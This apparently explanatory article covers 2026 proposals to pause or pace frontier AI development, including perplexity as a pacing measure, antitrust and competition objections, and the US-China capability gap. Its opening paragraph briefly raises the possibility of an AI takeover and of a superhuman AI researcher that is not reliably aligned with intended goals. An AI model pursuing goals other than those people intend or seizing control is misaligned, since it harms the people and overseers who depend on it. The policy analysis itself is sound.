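If a superhuman AI researcher is a year away, companies have little time to make it safe. During 2026, leaders of AI laboratories called for "pacing the frontier", or limiting how fast the most capable models improve. Lifland and colleagues want to go further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align such a system (make it reliably pursue the goals people intend), and that China could probably steal the method for training it. According to thezvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

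Limiting progress requires a way to measure it. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed perplexity as a pacing measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

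The measure takes little compute and is hard to improve by accident, but it covers only pretraining. A company could hold perplexity constant and still improve its models a lot through reinforcement learning, better tools or longer reasoning. Scores are also comparable only if companies use the same text and adjust for how each model divides text into tokens.

Critics of the proposals argue that a company can slow down without anyone's permission, and that suspending antitrust law so that rivals can agree on a pace would create a cartel. Some doubt that outside evaluators are independent enough to police the industry. Others see self-interest in the proposals, because a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims, and customers prefer models that behave predictably.

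ATEMPORARY slowdown can be a good idea even if self-interest motivates it, but a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. The August update put the best Chinese models about four months behind the American ones on the capability index, and suggested the true gap might be larger. A pause by American companies alone could therefore use up their lead within months, and a longer one would need China's agreement.

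The forecasts' uncertainty supports arguments both for and against pausing now. If the critical period is 2027, waiting for better evidence could leave no time to act, but if Erdil is right, a long pause now would come more than a decade before the danger and delay useful technology. thezvi concludes that a plan should work in either case. Steps such as improving security and agreeing in advance on how to verify a pause fit that advice, because little would be lost by taking them if the forecasts are wrong.

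A successful slowdown would also make the forecasts harder to judge. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If companies hold back and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong unless they know how much compute and research the companies gave up.
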